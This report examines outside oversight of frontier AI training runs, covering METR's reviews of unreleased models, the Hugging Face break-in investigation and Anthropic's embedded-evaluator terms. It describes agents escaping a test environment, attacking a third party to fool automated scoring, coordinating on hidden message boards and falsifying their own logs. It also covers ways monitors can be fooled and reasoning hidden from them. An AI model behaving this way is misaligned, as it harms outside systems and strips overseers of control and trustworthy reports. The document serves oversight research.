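# Outside oversight of the most capable AI training runs, and exemptions from it

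## What it means to share oversight of a training run

Outside oversight of AI training means that people not controlled by a developer's management can examine the company's models and how it trains them, whether or not it releases them to the public. These outsiders are research nonprofits, private evaluation firms and government bodies. Oversight matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude).

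Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before release by sending it prompts through an API, a software interface that returns its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first assessment inside a frontier developer's own systems to March 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models.

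Both developers have since given outsiders more access, though on quite different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving employee-like access, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with pilots by four organisations.

### From pre-training to release

A training run is one continuous process of computing a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It starts with pre-training, in which software repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. Companies plan this stage long in advance. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a developer could tell a government before training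 begins, including the expected dates, the amount of computation, the datasets, the location of the computing cluster and the capability level that the company expects. He also wants monitoring during the run, because forecasts of capability from computation and data are inexact.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic check or another model scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. But the score can reward behaviour the developer didn't intend. If a model can pass a coding test by tampering with the test, RL strengthens the tampering. Mistakes in the set-up can also affect what is rewarded. Anthropic found that a technical error had let the model's scratchpad, its written working, affect the reward in 8% of training episodes. Charnock, Williams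 and colleagues cite this as pressure that could make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points. A series of them lets an examiner follow a tendency as it grows. During the RL training of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be undergoing an evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. An examiner with only the last checkpoint would have seen the final rate but not the increase. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, has pointed to a worse case, in which signs of such scheming can increase in mid-training and then drop out of view because the model no longer writes down the relevant reasoning or has learned to phrase it innocuously.

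Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, and it often starts before any public release. Definitions vary. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts only systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also buy it. Under the narrower definition, a model stops counting once it goes on sale, even if it is still writing the training code for its successor. The broader definition is used here because it fits the purpose of oversight better.

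Releasing the model is the last step, if it happens at all. The customer version may have safeguards that the internal version lacks, and internal agents may be able to do things no customer can, such as access the model's own parameters and launch training runs.

### Why the strongest model is usually out of sight

Only the developer can use a new model between its first useful checkpoint and its launch. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues quote a company statement that Anthropic's Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". The gap between the best internal model and the best public one may shrink to almost nothing on launch day, but it widens again as the next training run advances.

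Stix and colleagues add an economic reason for keeping a model internal. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a model that can do part of their work is very valuable in-house, especially to the company furthest ahead. Holding the model back also keeps competitors from learning about it. Stix and colleagues thought it likely that a growing number of the most capable systems would stay internal, possibly for as long as they are used.

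In April 2025 this was mostly a forecast, and they conceded that there was little public information about internal use. The evidence is firmer now, though much of it comes from the companies. Anthropic estimated that its staff had a fourfold average productivity gain from an early version of Mythos, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal ones. None of this measures how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and outsiders could hardly measure that gap without the access in dispute. Internal use matters to the public even if every released product is safe because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, what companies do with their internal models shapes later public models.

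### Four powers an outside party may hold

A training run is under multi-party oversight when at least one party besides the developer's management can examine, judge, report on or stop it. A party can have any one of these powers without the others.

- To examine is to get at the evidence. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" variant and the model's raw reasoning.
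- To judge is to reach one's own conclusion about whether the developer's claims hold up. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour.
- To publish is to tell the public without asking permission. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can do this at Anthropic, subject to limited redactions.
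- To stop is to halt the activity. The clearest example comes from outside AI: in US meat production, slaughter for human food cannot go ahead unless a federal inspector is present.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows that an outside evaluator can have the power to examine a model without the power to publish freely what it finds. METR could examine the model and form a view of it, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. Readers can't check whether OpenAI changed any findings, so they should give the post somewhat less weight than one that METR could have published over OpenAI's objection.

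Outsiders can also judge without examining very much. OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations, in which outsiders run the tests, from methodology reviews, in which they check the company's methods and evidence. It chose a review for a set of large-scale, worst-case experiments, reasoning that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise to run them. That is a fair reason, and the reviewers did find gaps relevant to the decision, but they largely had to trust OpenAI's account of how it ran the experiments.

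Outside evaluators lack the power to stop a training run. OpenAI itself halted training on 20 July 2026 by shutting down a service it used for training, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The proposals would not give evaluators a veto either. Charnock, Williams and colleagues consider escalation routes that run from a senior safety employee to the board and then to a government body, which might have the legal power to demand changes. Evaluators would have influence through what they report and to whom.

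### How a system ends up outside oversight

None of the developers discussed here openly defends a blanket exemption for its strongest systems, but in practice there are smaller, more technical limits on oversight. A carve-out, or exemption, is any rule, contract term or gap that leaves a run, a model or information about either outside oversight. This report's own classification divides carve-outs into six kinds.

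The plainest kind of exemption is an explicit exclusion, where a rule or contract names a class of system and leaves it out. Some laws do this with "research", a word loose enough to cover internal systems that are in use. The share of activity an exclusion leaves out is a poor guide to the share of risk it leaves out. OpenAI reported that its internal monitoring left less than 0.1% of traffic uncovered, yet the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in. That gap was in the company's own monitoring, not in outside oversight, but the same point applies to both.

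Other systems fall below a threshold. Belfield notes that frontier regulation often uses training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a proxy for which models need more scrutiny. The proxy is imperfect because a developer can also raise a model's effective capability by giving it more computation when it answers, which a count of training FLOP does not include. The threshold can also be an event, such as a planned public launch, in which case a model meant only for internal use does not trigger review.

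An overseer with a narrow scope can examine only part of the system. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo Research's access at OpenAI covers only the models, periods and questions the two have agreed on. A narrow scope can be legitimate. For example, one METR employee could hardly have covered all of Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks.

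When a company withholds access, outside reviewers lack the evidence to answer a question that is within their scope. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, faced this kind of limit when they investigated the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's premises and could not query the model involved.

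A publication limit lets the overseer learn things that the public cannot. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A limit can also apply to one type of evidence. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

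A review can also come too late. By the time outsiders receive a finished model, a warning sign from mid-training may have vanished, and the company may have been using the model for months. Tests of the finished safeguards can also be delayed until after launch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Assurance about the version customers received therefore rested on OpenAI's word.

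Developers have reasons for many of these limits. Anthropic argues that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computation and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock, Williams and colleagues take the concern about trade secrets seriously, and note that evaluators on site will see and overhear things that nobody meant to share. They propose giving evaluators generous access on site while controlling what information leaves, using company laptops, activity logs and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor.

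It also matters a great deal whether anyone can tell that a carve-out exists. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of Apollo's deal with OpenAI. Readers who know that an evaluator could not see some item can give the conclusion less weight, but they can't do this when the carve-out covers a model that no outsider has heard of.

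### Who receives the findings, and who controls the overseer

A reporting line is the person or body to whom an overseer answers and delivers findings. Everyday use of the term covers both relationships, but they can be with different parties. One party may receive the findings while another controls the overseer by setting its pay and budget and having the power to dismiss it.

A safety researcher on a developer's staff can deliver every report straight to the board while the head of research decides her bonus and whether she keeps her job. An outside evaluator can be in the reverse position, with its own funders and employment contracts but an agreement to give its findings only to the developer. Most real arrangements are mixed. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will publish what it finds, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers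 are the "primary audience".

Findings can go to a senior safety employee, the board or a comparable body, a government, or the public. A senior employee is quick to reach but may have reason to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to act on it. A board has more authority but can use it only if it is independent enough.

Other remedies limit a developer's control over its evaluators. Anthropic holds that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would also rule out payments that depend on the result. They point to US banking law, which bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work with a bank for one year after supervising it. A developer can also have some hold over outside evaluators it doesn't pay, if it decides who gets access and whether to invite them back.

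The cases that follow bear on three questions. Should the most capable training runs and models be wholly or partly exempt from shared oversight? Does a direct reporting line keep an overseer independent if the developer still controls its pay, budget or access? And how could outside oversight of these systems be designed to protect the secrets that developers and governments have good reason to keep?

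## METR's first reviews of unreleased models at four developers

METR, the nonprofit that evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran what was probably the first review to cover several developers' strongest internal models at once. It began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in late 2023. In a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that testing a model just before release is not an adequate way to manage risk, because the model can be dangerous earlier. In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers that autumn, METR set itself the bigger task of assessing the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI across the whole industry.

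### Who pays the evaluator

Donations fund METR, which raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment for risk assessments, but it accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter a model's use. According to its fundraising page on Every.org, *METR*, it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

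The rule seems to have been looser once. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in the undated *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The strict rule is probably the current one, because the Every.org page mentions the 2026 risk report. Donation rules don't remove another pressure Barnes described, which is that AI companies offer rapidly rising pay to the excellent researchers METR needs.

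None of these rules touches the hold that developers have through access.

### The pilot of February and March 2026

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published its findings in May. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chains of thought (the models' unedited written reasoning). Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

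METR assessed companies rather than individual models. This kind of review doesn't depend on a product launch, so it can cover a model that the company never intends to sell, and METR can repeat it periodically. METR had no established template to follow.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report, over which the companies "had no editorial control", according to a METR post reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. For example, a company could stop METR from publishing the share of its agents' activity that its monitors covered, but the agreement gave it no right to approve METR's verdict on the monitoring. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, to notify them, not to ask for approval, and made minor edits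 for accuracy or to add information.

METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. But METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the following month again needed OpenAI's approval.

The public report begins with a redaction summary statement, in which METR says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The statement works somewhat like an auditor's opinion, which can be clean or "qualified". It is useful to readers because METR saw the removed material and they can't. But it covers only what METR judged important to its conclusions about risk, and METR acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not consider those removals a reason to qualify its statement.

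Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not announce that it had left. Readers therefore know that four companies finished, but can't tell whether any others started. xAI, which has also given METR access and tokens for its work, is not among the four.

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commenting under METR's post concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which fits METR's own account. Given this dependence, the absence of criticism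 of any one company is weak evidence that the company was doing well.

### Means, motive and opportunity

In the pilot, METR focused mainly on rogue deployments, its term for sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether agents inside the four companies had the means to start one, whether they might try, and whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

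The evidence on agents' means in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) comes from six benchmarks (four of them METR's own), eight open-ended challenge tasks, and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling an adversary.

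METR assessed the agents' motive using incidents in public documents, incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool them. A METR employee who spent three weeks inside Anthropic did so with modest effort. However, the employee would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also read their notes and brainstorming, which is roughly what a monitor of a model's reasoning does. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard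 to do the same.

That argument depends on models having to write their reasoning down. Using private information about the models' architecture, METR concluded that none of the companies' strongest models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a written chain of thought. An outsider with only API access could hardly have established that. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. This is weaker support, since it rests on the companies' word and does not rule out accidents like the scratchpad error at Anthropic.

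METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

Between February and April, METR also surveyed technical workers about their use of AI, in a separate study relevant to how much these tools speed up research. METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026) drew on 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 48 founders and managers, and 129 academics and PhD students, so it doesn't measure work inside the four companies specifically. Respondents' median estimate of the change in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2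 times. Their median estimate for speed was higher, at 3 times, according to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher may quickly build a data dashboard that she would not have built by hand.

METR gave reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Angels Den adds that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and that METR paid about 70% of participants. People who like AI tools are presumably more willing to answer a long survey about them, so the figures may well be too high.

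### The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until 20 July 2026, about a week after the attack peaked. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done.

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July. A day later it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six resembled questions in the proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed.

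The agreement excluded several topics, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies would help (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). For oversight of training runs, the most important omission is how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had asked in its proposal to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and had suggested experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

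The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each a log of a single agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts. Late on the final day, it also gave them a full copy of the message board through which the agents had coordinated. In their first report, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data. OpenAI chose to proceed without the broader data, because reconstructing it would take substantial extra time, and invited them back to work with what they had.

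During the second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise on about 300 attack-related messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then used a simple search to assemble a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts and invited them back for a third visit. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them and identified a likely author for nearly all the rest.

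This method is good because it tests a developer's selection of evidence against a second record. Its weak point is that the second record could itself have been altered. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the message board before OpenAI copied it, but they could not rule it out. They also depended on OpenAI's willingness to act on the result. Without the third invitation, the published report would have rested on less than a third of the activity.

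About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test's automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The reviewers could not query the main model involved, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the most informative experiment, which was to put the model in slightly different situations and see whether it did the same thing or something worse. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model, and whether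 the model had generated training data for other models was outside the review's scope.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators handed most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early automated search for deception missed that some agents in the transcripts had falsified entries in the logs of their own actions. A later search found such entries in at least 96 transcripts.

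GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. So the report's positive findings are more reliable than its negative ones. Even if Sol was unreliable, it could still find real examples of a behavior, and people can check a sample of them. The finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans is less reliable because it depends on Sol not having missed much.

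OpenAI had more control over this report than the four companies had over the pilot's. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to include thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had contained over 100, and they paraphrased some of the others. They also changed structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced some of their decisions. They stood by their conclusions and issued the same kind of redaction statement as in the pilot.

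OpenAI published its own account on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking it was not part of their job. Forlini noted that OpenAI's account omitted the exact prompt it had given the agents. The outside report partly described that prompt, in which OpenAI made clear that agents should use only the one intended method and claimed that other approaches would fail.

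### What a planned review and an incident review can establish

In the pilot, METR had access to live models, so it could set its own tasks and find out what the strongest systems could do. In the investigation, it had a detailed record of what one company's agents had done over about a week, but it could not run the main model again. Planned reviews are therefore better for estimating what might happen, while incident reviews show how models behaved under working conditions, including failures that nobody had thought to test for.

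The July incident also showed that agents' weakness at stealth offers little protection when nobody is looking. In the pilot, METR had found agents weak at stealth and had thought that monitoring their reasoning would probably work. In July the agents apparently made little effort to hide from people, but OpenAI still took about a week to notice, partly because the monitors that read reasoning were not running on those tests. The incident is consistent with METR's claim that agents could not withstand an *active* investigation, because OpenAI wasn't conducting one. It isn't clear that the incident counts as a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had launched the agents itself.

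Neither review followed a training run as it happened. The pilot covered four weeks ending in mid-March, and the unsanctioned message boards appeared in training in May. METR tentatively planned its next such exercise for late 2026. A review once or twice a year can easily miss a model that a company trains, uses and retires between reviews.

A rule that exempted unreleased systems would not have applied to the main model in the attack, which OpenAI said it never intended for production. A company-wide review like the pilot could have included the model if OpenAI had put it forward. Outsiders have little way of checking that the model a company hands over is its strongest.

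Companies also have a security reason to control what evaluators take away. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. Still, an evaluator that holds secrets from four developers is an attractive target, which strengthens the case for on-site access.

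Participation in both reviews was voluntary. A company could decline the pilot, or leave it without the public finding out. OpenAI requested the July investigation, chose its dates, and decided each time whether the investigators could return. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and companies to be legally required to submit to investigation after a severe enough incident. The advocacy group Secure AI Now used the pilot to argue in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory.

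The argument for the voluntary approach is that it gave outsiders access. Four competitors showed METR their strongest models, and OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of an embarrassing failure. Letting companies withdraw silently is a reasonable concession for a first attempt, but it would be a poor permanent rule, because the company with the most worrying model has the strongest reason to withdraw. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It has since obtained employee-level access at Anthropic and returned to OpenAI to test OpenAI's monitoring, in both cases with the company's agreement.

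## Anthropic's employee-level access for METR

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly, and he made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic, when it took this step, argued that outsiders working on site would narrow the gap between what the company knows about its models and what anyone checking on it can know, without the company having to publish sensitive details. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect.

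The Decoder reported that Amodei had asked in June for mandatory third-party testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency able to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The September commitment was voluntary and gave nobody that power. But Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence".

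### The negotiations over publication

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. This is at most a partial denial, since Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new firms' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to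 redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies said they worried that people working inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would reduce the risk of leaks, but employees are less likely to volunteer bad news when a colleague is watching, and a bar on working at two companies could make it harder to compare developers. Redaction was also hard to settle, because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can be evidence about a model's risk.

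In a public letter in September, signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

### The terms of 15 October

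Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment (making a model's aims match its developer's intentions), but encouragement alone is weaker than a right to private interviews.

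In return, the METR team has accepted binding agreements and works behind an internal information barrier. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Press accounts differ on how the arrangement treats customer data, legally privileged material (such as exchanges with the company's lawyers) and model architecture (the design of the neural network). NDTV describes all three as off limits, which would mean that METR doesn't see them. CNA, carrying an earlier version of the Reuters story, and UA.News say that Anthropic can redact them from METR's reports. The difference matters because METR can base its conclusions only on what it has seen.

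Clubic's fuller account suggests that both descriptions are partly right. According to Clubic, the three categories are outside METR's normal access, but Anthropic generally tries to share architectural information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic can also require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. Most likely, METR ordinarily sees none of the three, and Anthropic can remove any sensitive details from them that reach a draft.

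If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly and describe the kind of information missing without revealing the content. METR has already read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly discussed the company's redactions, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A public objection somewhat damages Anthropic's credibility, which should discourage frivolous redactions. But it doesn't restore the missing evidence, and readers can't tell from the objection alone who is right.

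METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators.

| Tier | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrowly defined question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information than in tier 1 | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can dispute publicly |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Much the same as in tier 2 |

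METR is the only evaluator in tier 3. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, is in tier 1, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

Starting new evaluators on a small task makes some sense, but requiring approval gives the weakest rights to the evaluators whose relationship with the company is least tested. Anthropic has also reported a failure in SecureBio's subject area. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the August report, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests. If SecureBio thought Anthropic had understated such a problem, it would need Anthropic's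 permission to say so publicly.

### Unreleased models and unfinished runs

The reported terms do not exempt unreleased models. According to Clubic, Anthropic has four requirements for outside evaluation: expertise, independence, freedom to publish, and access that extends to training and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, also covers an internal system called Model 2.

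A separate METR study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research better shows what outsiders have seen in practice. METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study covered three unreleased systems: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, which finished in August–September; and Model 4, which finished in September–October. So METR staff were already working there while Anthropic was still training Model 4.

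METR received measurements from pre-training and RL, training compute figures, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for future models. This is far more than an evaluator learns from a finished model through an API, but less than testing checkpoints during a run would provide. The reported terms neither include nor rule out such testing.

The study also shows what outsiders would miss if they could examine only released models. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration in AI progress becomes visible only when internal models are counted. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and its rate otherwise stayed the same. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated rate of progress only from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and METR's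 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But the internal models make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a one-off.

### When an architectural detail matters

Many details of a model's architecture have little bearing on whether it is dangerous. The exact width of its layers, for example, may interest a competitor much more than a risk assessor. But whether the model can reason at length without writing anything down is relevant to assessing its risk.

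An ordinary language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or word fragment it produces, so it largely has to write out the steps of a long chain of reasoning, and a monitor can read them. Developers could instead build a model that passes its internal numerical state back through the network many times before it writes anything. This might make the model more capable, but it would also let the model plan at length without revealing the plan to a monitor that reads its written reasoning.

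In its February and March pilot, METR based its confidence in monitoring on this kind of information, which the October terms restrict by default.

Suppose Anthropic trained a model that could reason silently and told METR, but then redacted that detail. METR could still publish its view of the risk and object to the redaction. But it might struggle to explain its reasons, because warning that monitors of written reasoning are unreliable for a particular model would give competitors a strong hint about its design. METR had a similar problem in its study of AI research at Anthropic, where it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

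If Anthropic didn't share the detail at all, METR would be in a worse position. It could report that it had no access to the architecture and that its conclusion assumed a conventional design, but it could not warn anyone that the assumption was false. Anthropic is willing to share architectural facts when the stakes justify it, but this helps only if the people deciding recognise that the stakes are high, or if METR knows what to ask. Anthropic could reduce this problem by telling METR, for every new model, how much serial reasoning the model can do without writing it down, and showing METR enough to check the answer. This would reveal much less than the full design.

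Anthropic set the limit because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. METR (2026) says that, to protect confidential information, it restricts most services to preapproved devices, allows only approved software on its computers, and limits researchers to transcripts from models they have permission to see. These measures protect better against outside attackers and casual disclosure than against the use of what evaluators remember. An evaluator who understands a valuable architectural idea can't unlearn it before visiting a competitor, so some limit is reasonable. Barring evaluators from moving between companies for a period would address this problem more directly, but it would make METR's work somewhat harder to staff.

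### Six people, chosen by the company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He welcomed the access but expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with training documentation, incident reports and evaluation results, while also designing its own tests. Large banks, by contrast, get rotating teams of examiners who follow long-established procedures. Krell would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

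He is right about the volume of transcripts. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 of them, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The company found no further case of similar or worse severity. Six people could not carefully read even a thousandth of the flagged transcripts, so they have to depend on automated searches, including searches run by the models under examination.

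But the fourth incident also shows how a small team can be useful. Anthropic's staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside review helped expose the gap before METR had read the new evidence. Reviewers can also take random samples to test whether a company's larger search was complete, as METR and Redwood Research did in the Hugging Face investigation. A team of six can probably do a few investigations well, but the public could infer very little from its silence about everything else.

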